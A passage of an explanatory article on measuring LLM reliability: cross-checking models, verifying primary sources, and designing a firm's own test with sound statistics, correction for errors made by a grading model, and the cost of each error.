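The format of the questions also matters. Chen took 79 science questions that at least one model had answered correctly as multiple choice and asked them again without the options. All the models failed on 10 of them (12.7%), so some of the earlier right answers were presumably lucky guesses. Some right answers on the Colombian law test were probably lucky guesses too, since the 15 models chose from only four options. The 98.4% therefore likely overstates how often at least one model could answer correctly without guessing.

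Combining models can still improve accuracy slightly if the models are about equally good. In one of Chen's tests, three answers from different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average. With models of unequal accuracy, a vote among three scored an average of 10 points lower than the best of the three on a hard test.

### When a second model is worth asking

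A second model helps most when models tend to give different wrong answers. Invented references usually differ because there are so many plausible titles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that when three or more models gave the same reference, it matched a real publication 95.6% of the time, compared with roughly one time in six for a reference from a single model. Asking one model repeatedly worked nearly as well. A reference that a model gave in at least two of three runs was real 88.9% of the time.

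But models can agree even on things that one of them made up. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), 13 older models answered one another's questions about concepts that didn't exist. On average, their answers matched the inventing model's answer 54% of the time.

A second model can also help find faults, since a person can check each fault it reports. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%.

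The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer than from the use of a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also couldn't confirm that all the records of Claude's reviews were unedited, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### Checking a primary source

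A primary source, such as a statute, a court ruling or the paper behind a citation, can supply evidence that no model has. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small open-weight models judge short factual claims, first from memory and then with a trusted reference text. Half of the claims contained an altered number.

| Rule for accepting a claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
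|---|---|---|
| At least two models accept it from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| All three accept it from memory | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| As above, but use the reference if they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Use the reference for every claim that at least two accept | 0% | 58.1% |
| Use the reference for every claim | 0% | 100% |

Checking the source only when the three models disagreed let through a fifth of the false claims, because all three had accepted them. Checking the claims that the models agreed on eliminated those errors. Checking every claim also recovered the true ones that the models had wrongly rejected.

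These are best-case results, since each reference directly contradicted the altered number. A panel of larger models, judging from memory, accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims. When Zhou and Lin gave the panel the abstracts of the relevant papers for those 44, it still accepted 2.

Finding the right text is harder than reading it. When a simple keyword search supplied the evidence, it often missed the relevant sentences, which mostly led the small models to reject true claims. They accepted only about 30% of true scientific claims, half as many as when they relied on memory, and about 2% of false ones.

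A reference can also distract a model from a fault in the claim itself, so checking a source doesn't replace reading the claim carefully. The panel accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims when it judged from memory, and 13.8% when it had a reference for every claim.

The Colombian law test includes questions that no number of models could settle reliably. Two of the ten hardest were about a government resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt. Another depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that, according to Manrique and colleagues, was too recent for the models' training data. Only one model in 15 got that question right, and a vote would have rejected that answer, though anyone with the ruling could have looked it up.

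A cited source is useful as a check only if it is the right one and the reader opens it. When the models in that test wrote free-text answers, only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model. Searching an index of publications reveals invented references, but not real ones that the model misreported.

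Web search doesn't make two chatbots independent either, because both may rely on the same mistaken page. If they do, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the page itself, and it is more useful to trace the claim to the document it came from.

Asking another model costs very little, while Zhou and Lin found that the main expense in checking a source is obtaining the reference. A second model is often enough for a low-stakes question with one short answer, but a drug dose or a legal deadline is worth checking against the source even when every model gives the same answer.

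## Measuring reliability for a particular use

Nobody can check every answer against its source. A firm that sends a model thousands of routine questions needs to know how often the model will be wrong, and whether another one would be wrong less often. The case for running its own test rests on three premises:

1. Reliability varies between models by amounts that matter.
2. Reputation, price, newness, general capability and a model's own confidence predict it too loosely.
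3. A modest test costs less than the errors it prevents.

### How much models vary

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they give false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of the questions accurately. Llama gave false answers to 30.0% and abstained on the rest, while Gemma hardly ever abstained and gave false answers to 58.7%.

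Published tests may exaggerate how much the choice of model matters for a particular use, because researchers choose hard or strange questions. If a firm's questions are easy, every model may get 99% of them right, and the choice hardly matters. That is surely true of some uses, but a firm can only tell whether it is true of its own by trying some of its questions. If it is, the firm can safely buy the cheapest model.

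### What other signs can predict

Price is of some use as a guide to reliability. Jackson and colleagues found that models that cost more to run generally had better net scores, but Claude 4.5 Haiku beat GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which both cost substantially more. A company's reputation is a weaker guide, since o4-mini gave far more wrong answers than GPT-5-mini, which came from the same company. Newness and capability are also limited guides. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that reliability has improved less than capability, and that reasoning models gained more in accuracy than in reliability.

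A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone pick out its wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time.

A fair objection is that stronger models often make fewer errors. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) compared six models on difficult mathematics problems. If delay cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. They conclude that firms should usually use the most powerful model, because errors are likely to cost far more than running it.

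Choosing the most powerful model is a good default for someone who can't run a test. But which model is "most powerful" depends on the task. o3 beat GPT-5 mini by 41 points when answering from memory and lost by 22 when given a document. Zellinger and Thomson's results also include an exception to the default. Llama 3.1 405B did poorly alone, but a system in which it answered first and sent the questions it was unsure about to a stronger model beat the stronger model alone, even when a mistake cost thousands of dollars.

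Public scores help a firm draw up a shortlist, but they measure how models perform on other people's questions and prompts. They can also be too coarse. Jackson and colleagues warn that the 600 questions they published in 2025 are too few to give reliable results for a single domain. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites research in which just reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places in a ranking.

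### Whether a test pays for itself

Expert answers can be expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract.

A firm that already has answered questions in its files can do it for far less. Suppose an accountancy firm wants a model to answer its staff's tax questions. Preparing 200 old questions at 15 minutes each, with staff time at $80 an hour, costs $4,000. Running three models five times on each question produces 3,000 answers, which at one or two cents each costs less than $100. (Long documents or long reasoning would cost more.)

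If the test leads the firm to choose a model that is wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%, and its staff ask 2,000 questions a month, the firm avoids 100 mistakes a month. At $20 a mistake, the savings cover the cost of the test in two months. At 50 questions a month, that would take more than six years, so the third premise doesn't hold for firms that ask few questions unless their mistakes are expensive.

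Test results may also be out of date within months. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led AA-Omniscience with a net score of 33, according to Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, but by September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The questions stay useful for longer, and writing them was nearly all of the work, so testing the next model only requires running them and marking the answers.

### Choosing the questions

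The accountancy firm should draw its 200 questions at random from its records. If staff pick questions from memory, they will pick the interesting ones, and the error rate will apply only to questions like those. Someone competent needs to confirm that each answer is correct and up to date, since tax rules change.

Some of the questions should have no answer. Staff may ask for a figure that isn't in a client's file, or about a tax relief that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on made-up concepts. Among six main models, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models hallucinated less when asked whether a concept existed (16.2% on average) than when asked what it meant (33.4%). The firm should therefore write these questions the way staff would ask them, with the false assumption built in.

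Models that often abstained on the made-up concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A test made only of unanswerable questions would reward a model for declining everything, so the firm needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. If its random sample contains few unanswerable ones, it can write 30 or 40 more and report their results separately. Including them in the overall error rate would distort it, because unanswerable questions would be more common in the test than in the firm's work.

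### Fixing the set-up and recording the answers

The firm should record the exact model version, host, system prompt, reasoning effort and search setting, and keep them the same throughout, because changing any of them can change the score. It can't rely on the default settings in standard testing software, because they differ between programs. Epoch AI found that common programs for running one science test had default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

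Turning the temperature down to get steadier scores is a mistake unless the firm will use the model at that temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question always right or always wrong, so its answers no longer vary between runs. But the variance between questions triples, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variance.

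Each response goes into one of five groups: right, partly right, wrong, abstained or failed. A failed request or a cut-off answer is the host's fault and reveals little about the model's knowledge. For its regular benchmark results, Epoch AI usually reruns such failures until none remain.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting the abstention rate alongside accuracy for each type of question. It also distinguishes a model that lacks the answer from one that declines because of a safety policy. Giving a model more knowledge won't stop it from refusing to discuss tax evasion with an accountant, for example.

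The firm has to decide how to grade borderline responses before it sees any results. Under the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, for example, a response that admits ignorance and then suggests two names, one of them correct, counts as an abstention. A firm whose staff would act on such a suggestion might prefer to count the response as an answer.

### What 200 questions can establish

Suppose the model gets 10 of the 200 questions wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but another 200 questions from the same files would probably have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true error rate in about 95% of tests.

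The usual formula for the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. Here it gives 2.0% to 8.0%. Bowyer and colleagues show that this method is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If the model makes no errors on the test, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to make one.

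They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Wrong answers | Questions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 10 | 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 20 | 200 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

When a model makes no errors on a test, dividing three by the number of questions gives a rough upper limit on its true error rate. A model with a true error rate of 3% has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of answering 100 questions without a mistake. No errors in 100 is therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, which would mean 60 mistakes a month on 2,000 questions. (The Wilson figure is a little higher because it is the top of a two-sided interval.)

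### Why five repeats of 200 questions are not 1,000 questions

Running each question five times gives 1,000 answers, but they are not 1,000 independent results. If the model gets the same 10 questions wrong in every run, the firm has 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and has learned nothing new about the other questions its staff might ask. Putting 1,000 into the formula would still narrow the interval to 3.8% to 6.5%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing models, warns that treating repeats as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

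How much the repeats are worth depends on the correlation r between two answers to the same question, where 1 means that they are always both right or both wrong. With n questions and K repeats, the equivalent number of separate questions is

nK / (1 + (K − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Value of 200 questions, five times each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 questions |
| 0.33 | about 430 |
| 0.8 | about 240 |
| 1 | 200 |

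The second row matches one of Miller's examples, in which question difficulty is spread evenly. In that case, even unlimited repeats would be equivalent to only 600 questions. Models repeat many of their errors, so a firm's results may well be closer to the third row.

The remedy is to average the five results for each question and calculate the margin of error from the 200 averages. The same caution applies when several questions concern one document. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct margin was three times as wide as one calculated as if every question were independent. If the accountants' 200 questions come from 40 client files, the firm has to treat the files, rather than the questions, as independent.

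Whether to repeat questions or add new ones depends on what each costs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeats helps a great deal. Messing found that on a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions first and then on new wordings of the prompt. These results are compatible, because new questions are better when they cost no more than repeats, as in Messing's test, which drew on a ready-made pool of 200. For the accountants, another question costs $20 of staff time and another run costs a cent or two, so they should repeat the questions they have.

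### Comparing models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 20 of the 200 questions wrong and model B gets 10 wrong. The firm may still be able to tell the models apart even though their intervals overlap, because both answered the same questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 178 | 2 |
| A wrong | 12 | 8 |

The 178 questions that both models got right and the 8 that both got wrong don't favour either model. On the other 14, A was wrong 12 times and B twice. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so B is very probably better.

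If the models had never been wrong on the same question, the split would have been 20 to 10, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Each model's total is the same in both cases, so the firm needs the results for each question, not just the scores.

Comparing two models on the same questions, and asking each question several times, can let a short test detect much smaller gaps. On a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that these two methods together cut the smallest statistically significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Miller is less optimistic, partly because he requires an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In his example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. He suggests using about 1,000 questions to detect a gap of three points. With 200 questions, a tester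 can identify a clearly bad model but often can't tell which of two good models is better.

Testing more models creates more chances to mistake luck for a real difference. Five models make ten pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of this error, at least one error would occur 40% of the time. *evalci* adjusts for every comparison made, including those the user doesn't report. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten and accepts a difference only if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

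### Correcting for the grader

A person can mark 200 answers in a day, but 3,000 is a job for a grading model, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of right ones. If the true error rate is e, the rate it reports is 0.90e + 0.03(1 − e). Solving for e gives

e = (observed rate − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03)

An observed rate of 8% therefore implies a true rate of 0.05 / 0.87, or about 5.7%. In 1,000 answers, about 57 are wrong, and the grader catches 52 of them. It also flags 28 of the 943 correct answers, so about a third of its flags are false alarms. An observed rate of 2% would imply a negative true rate, which would suggest that the grader's false-alarm rate is lower than the firm thought.

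Epidemiologists have used this correction for screening tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to grading models and accounts for the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. If the firm measured those rates on 50 wrong answers and 100 right ones that a person had marked, the paper's basic formula would put the true error rate on a test of 200 answers between about 0% and 11%. Ignoring the uncertainty about the grader would give 1% to 10%.

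Nearly all of the extra width comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of the model's answers are right. The firm should therefore spend most of its marking time on right answers.

The figures in this example are realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%). The second rate is uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.1% to 9.0%.

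A firm that compares two models shouldn't assume that the grader is equally accurate on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

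Fiedler recommends marking a sample of each model's answers by hand. A useful warning sign is a low value for the share of errors the grader catches minus the share of right answers it flags as wrong. This difference is 0.87 in the firm's example but was only 0.09 for Gemma. With a grader that poor, even the best correction overstated Gemma's lead threefold, so the sensible course is to find another grader.

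The choice of grader can affect the result more than anything else in the set-up. In Messing's analysis of a safety test with three graders, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Averaging over three graders and three prompts halved the margin of error, though the graders can still make the same mistakes.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

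Writing an answer key is the expensive part, so a firm may be tempted to skip it and count an answer as right if the model keeps giving it. In October 2026, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested this idea in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered finance questions, most of them from professional exams, and did no grading despite the paper's title. The researchers varied each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options.

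Of 2,014 wrong results, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, a common threshold for accepting an answer. In 77.7% of those 1,213, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Accepting only results that met the threshold would have kept 90% of all results and cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would still have been accepted. Raising the threshold to perfect agreement hardly helped.

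A second model was also a poor safeguard, because the two models shared consistent errors 3.54 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

The study's 23,170 results come from only about 800 questions, so its very small p-values, which treat the results as independent, exaggerate the precision. The main percentages are still informative. Zhang and colleagues advise testing such a filter on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on it, to estimate how many errors it lets through.

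### Wrong keys and leaked questions

Some apparent errors come from mistakes in the answer key. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can fail an exact match because the key leaves it out. If 3% of the firm's key is wrong, a model with a true error rate of 5% will appear to be wrong nearly 8% of the time, and a perfect model 3% of the time. Mistakes in the key therefore account for a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

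The firm should recheck every question a model got wrong, starting with those on which several models gave the same unexpected answer. The models may share a misconception, or they may be right. The firm should also recheck some answers marked right, since correcting the apparent errors alone can only raise the score.

Leaked questions can instead make a score too high, because a model that saw a question and its answer in training may answer it correctly without being able to answer similar ones. Jackson and colleagues originally kept 90% of their questions private for this reason. Epoch AI adds that an agent with web access may find the test online, so evaluators have to maintain a list of blocked sites.

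Questions from a firm's private files are unlikely to be in any training set, which is an advantage over public benchmarks. They can still enter one later if the host's terms allow training on customers' requests. The firm can also spoil the test by adjusting its prompt until the model answers the 200 questions well. Setting 100 of them aside until the prompt is final prevents this, though the confidence interval will be wider with fewer questions.

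### Retesting after an update

The firm should run the test again when the model, host, prompt or documents change, and every few months even if nothing seems to have changed. A different score isn't enough to show that the model has changed, because scores also vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this variation by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, and the accountants could do the same. The paper also resamples whole questions when calculating uncertainty, so that several versions of a question don't count as separate evidence.

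The test design also specifies in advance how large a change would matter. Otherwise, a firm that finds no significant difference may conclude that the update is safe when the test was too small to detect a harmful change. Suppose the old and new versions differ on 10 of the 200 questions, and each is right on five of those. The measured change in the error rate is zero, but the true change could be about three percentage points either way. The firm could rule out a rise of five points but not one of two.

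### Choosing a model by the cost of a mistake

The net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right one is good, and a firm can replace that assumption with its own costs. Zellinger and Thomson add up what each question costs: the price of running the model, a price for delay, a price for each error and a price for each abstention. Leaving out running costs and delay, which are often small, the total is

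(wrong answers × cost of an error) + (abstentions × cost of an abstention)

Two invented models, Bold and Careful, take the accountants' test. Bold gets 180 questions right and 16 wrong, and abstains on 4. Careful gets 150 right and 4 wrong, and abstains on 46. When a model abstains, staff look up the answer, which costs $5. The last column shows the cost of looking up all 200 answers without a model, assuming staff make no mistakes.

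| Cost of an error | Bold | Careful | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100 | $250 | $1,000 |
| $17.50 | $300 | $300 | $1,000 |
| $50 | $820 | $430 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $8,020 | $2,230 | $1,000 |

Bold is cheaper than Careful only when an error costs less than $17.50. Bold has the higher accuracy (90% against 75%) and the higher net score (82 against 73), so a buyer who went by either figure would pick the more expensive model whenever an error costs more than $17.50. If an error costs more than about $190, neither model is worth using without a check on every answer.

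The switching point is uncertain. Careful's four errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of 0.8% to 5.0%, and that range alone would put the switching point anywhere from about $15 to $35. This doesn't affect the choice if an error costs the firm $2 or $100, but if it costs $25, it would be worth paying to test more questions.

The same costs determine when a model should abstain. If a mistake costs $50 and a lookup costs $5, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, which is the same threshold as with a nine-point penalty.

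Putting a price on an error is the hardest step. Zellinger and Thomson suggest about $1 per error for a shop's search engine and more than $100 for medical notes. For a wrong diagnosis, they multiply a typical malpractice payment of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about one in 1,500, and get $333. They also give the figure as about $1,000. Both figures leave out the harm to patients who never sue, so the real cost is surely higher. A firm that can't settle on a price can calculate its costs at several prices, as in the table, and see whether its choice changes.
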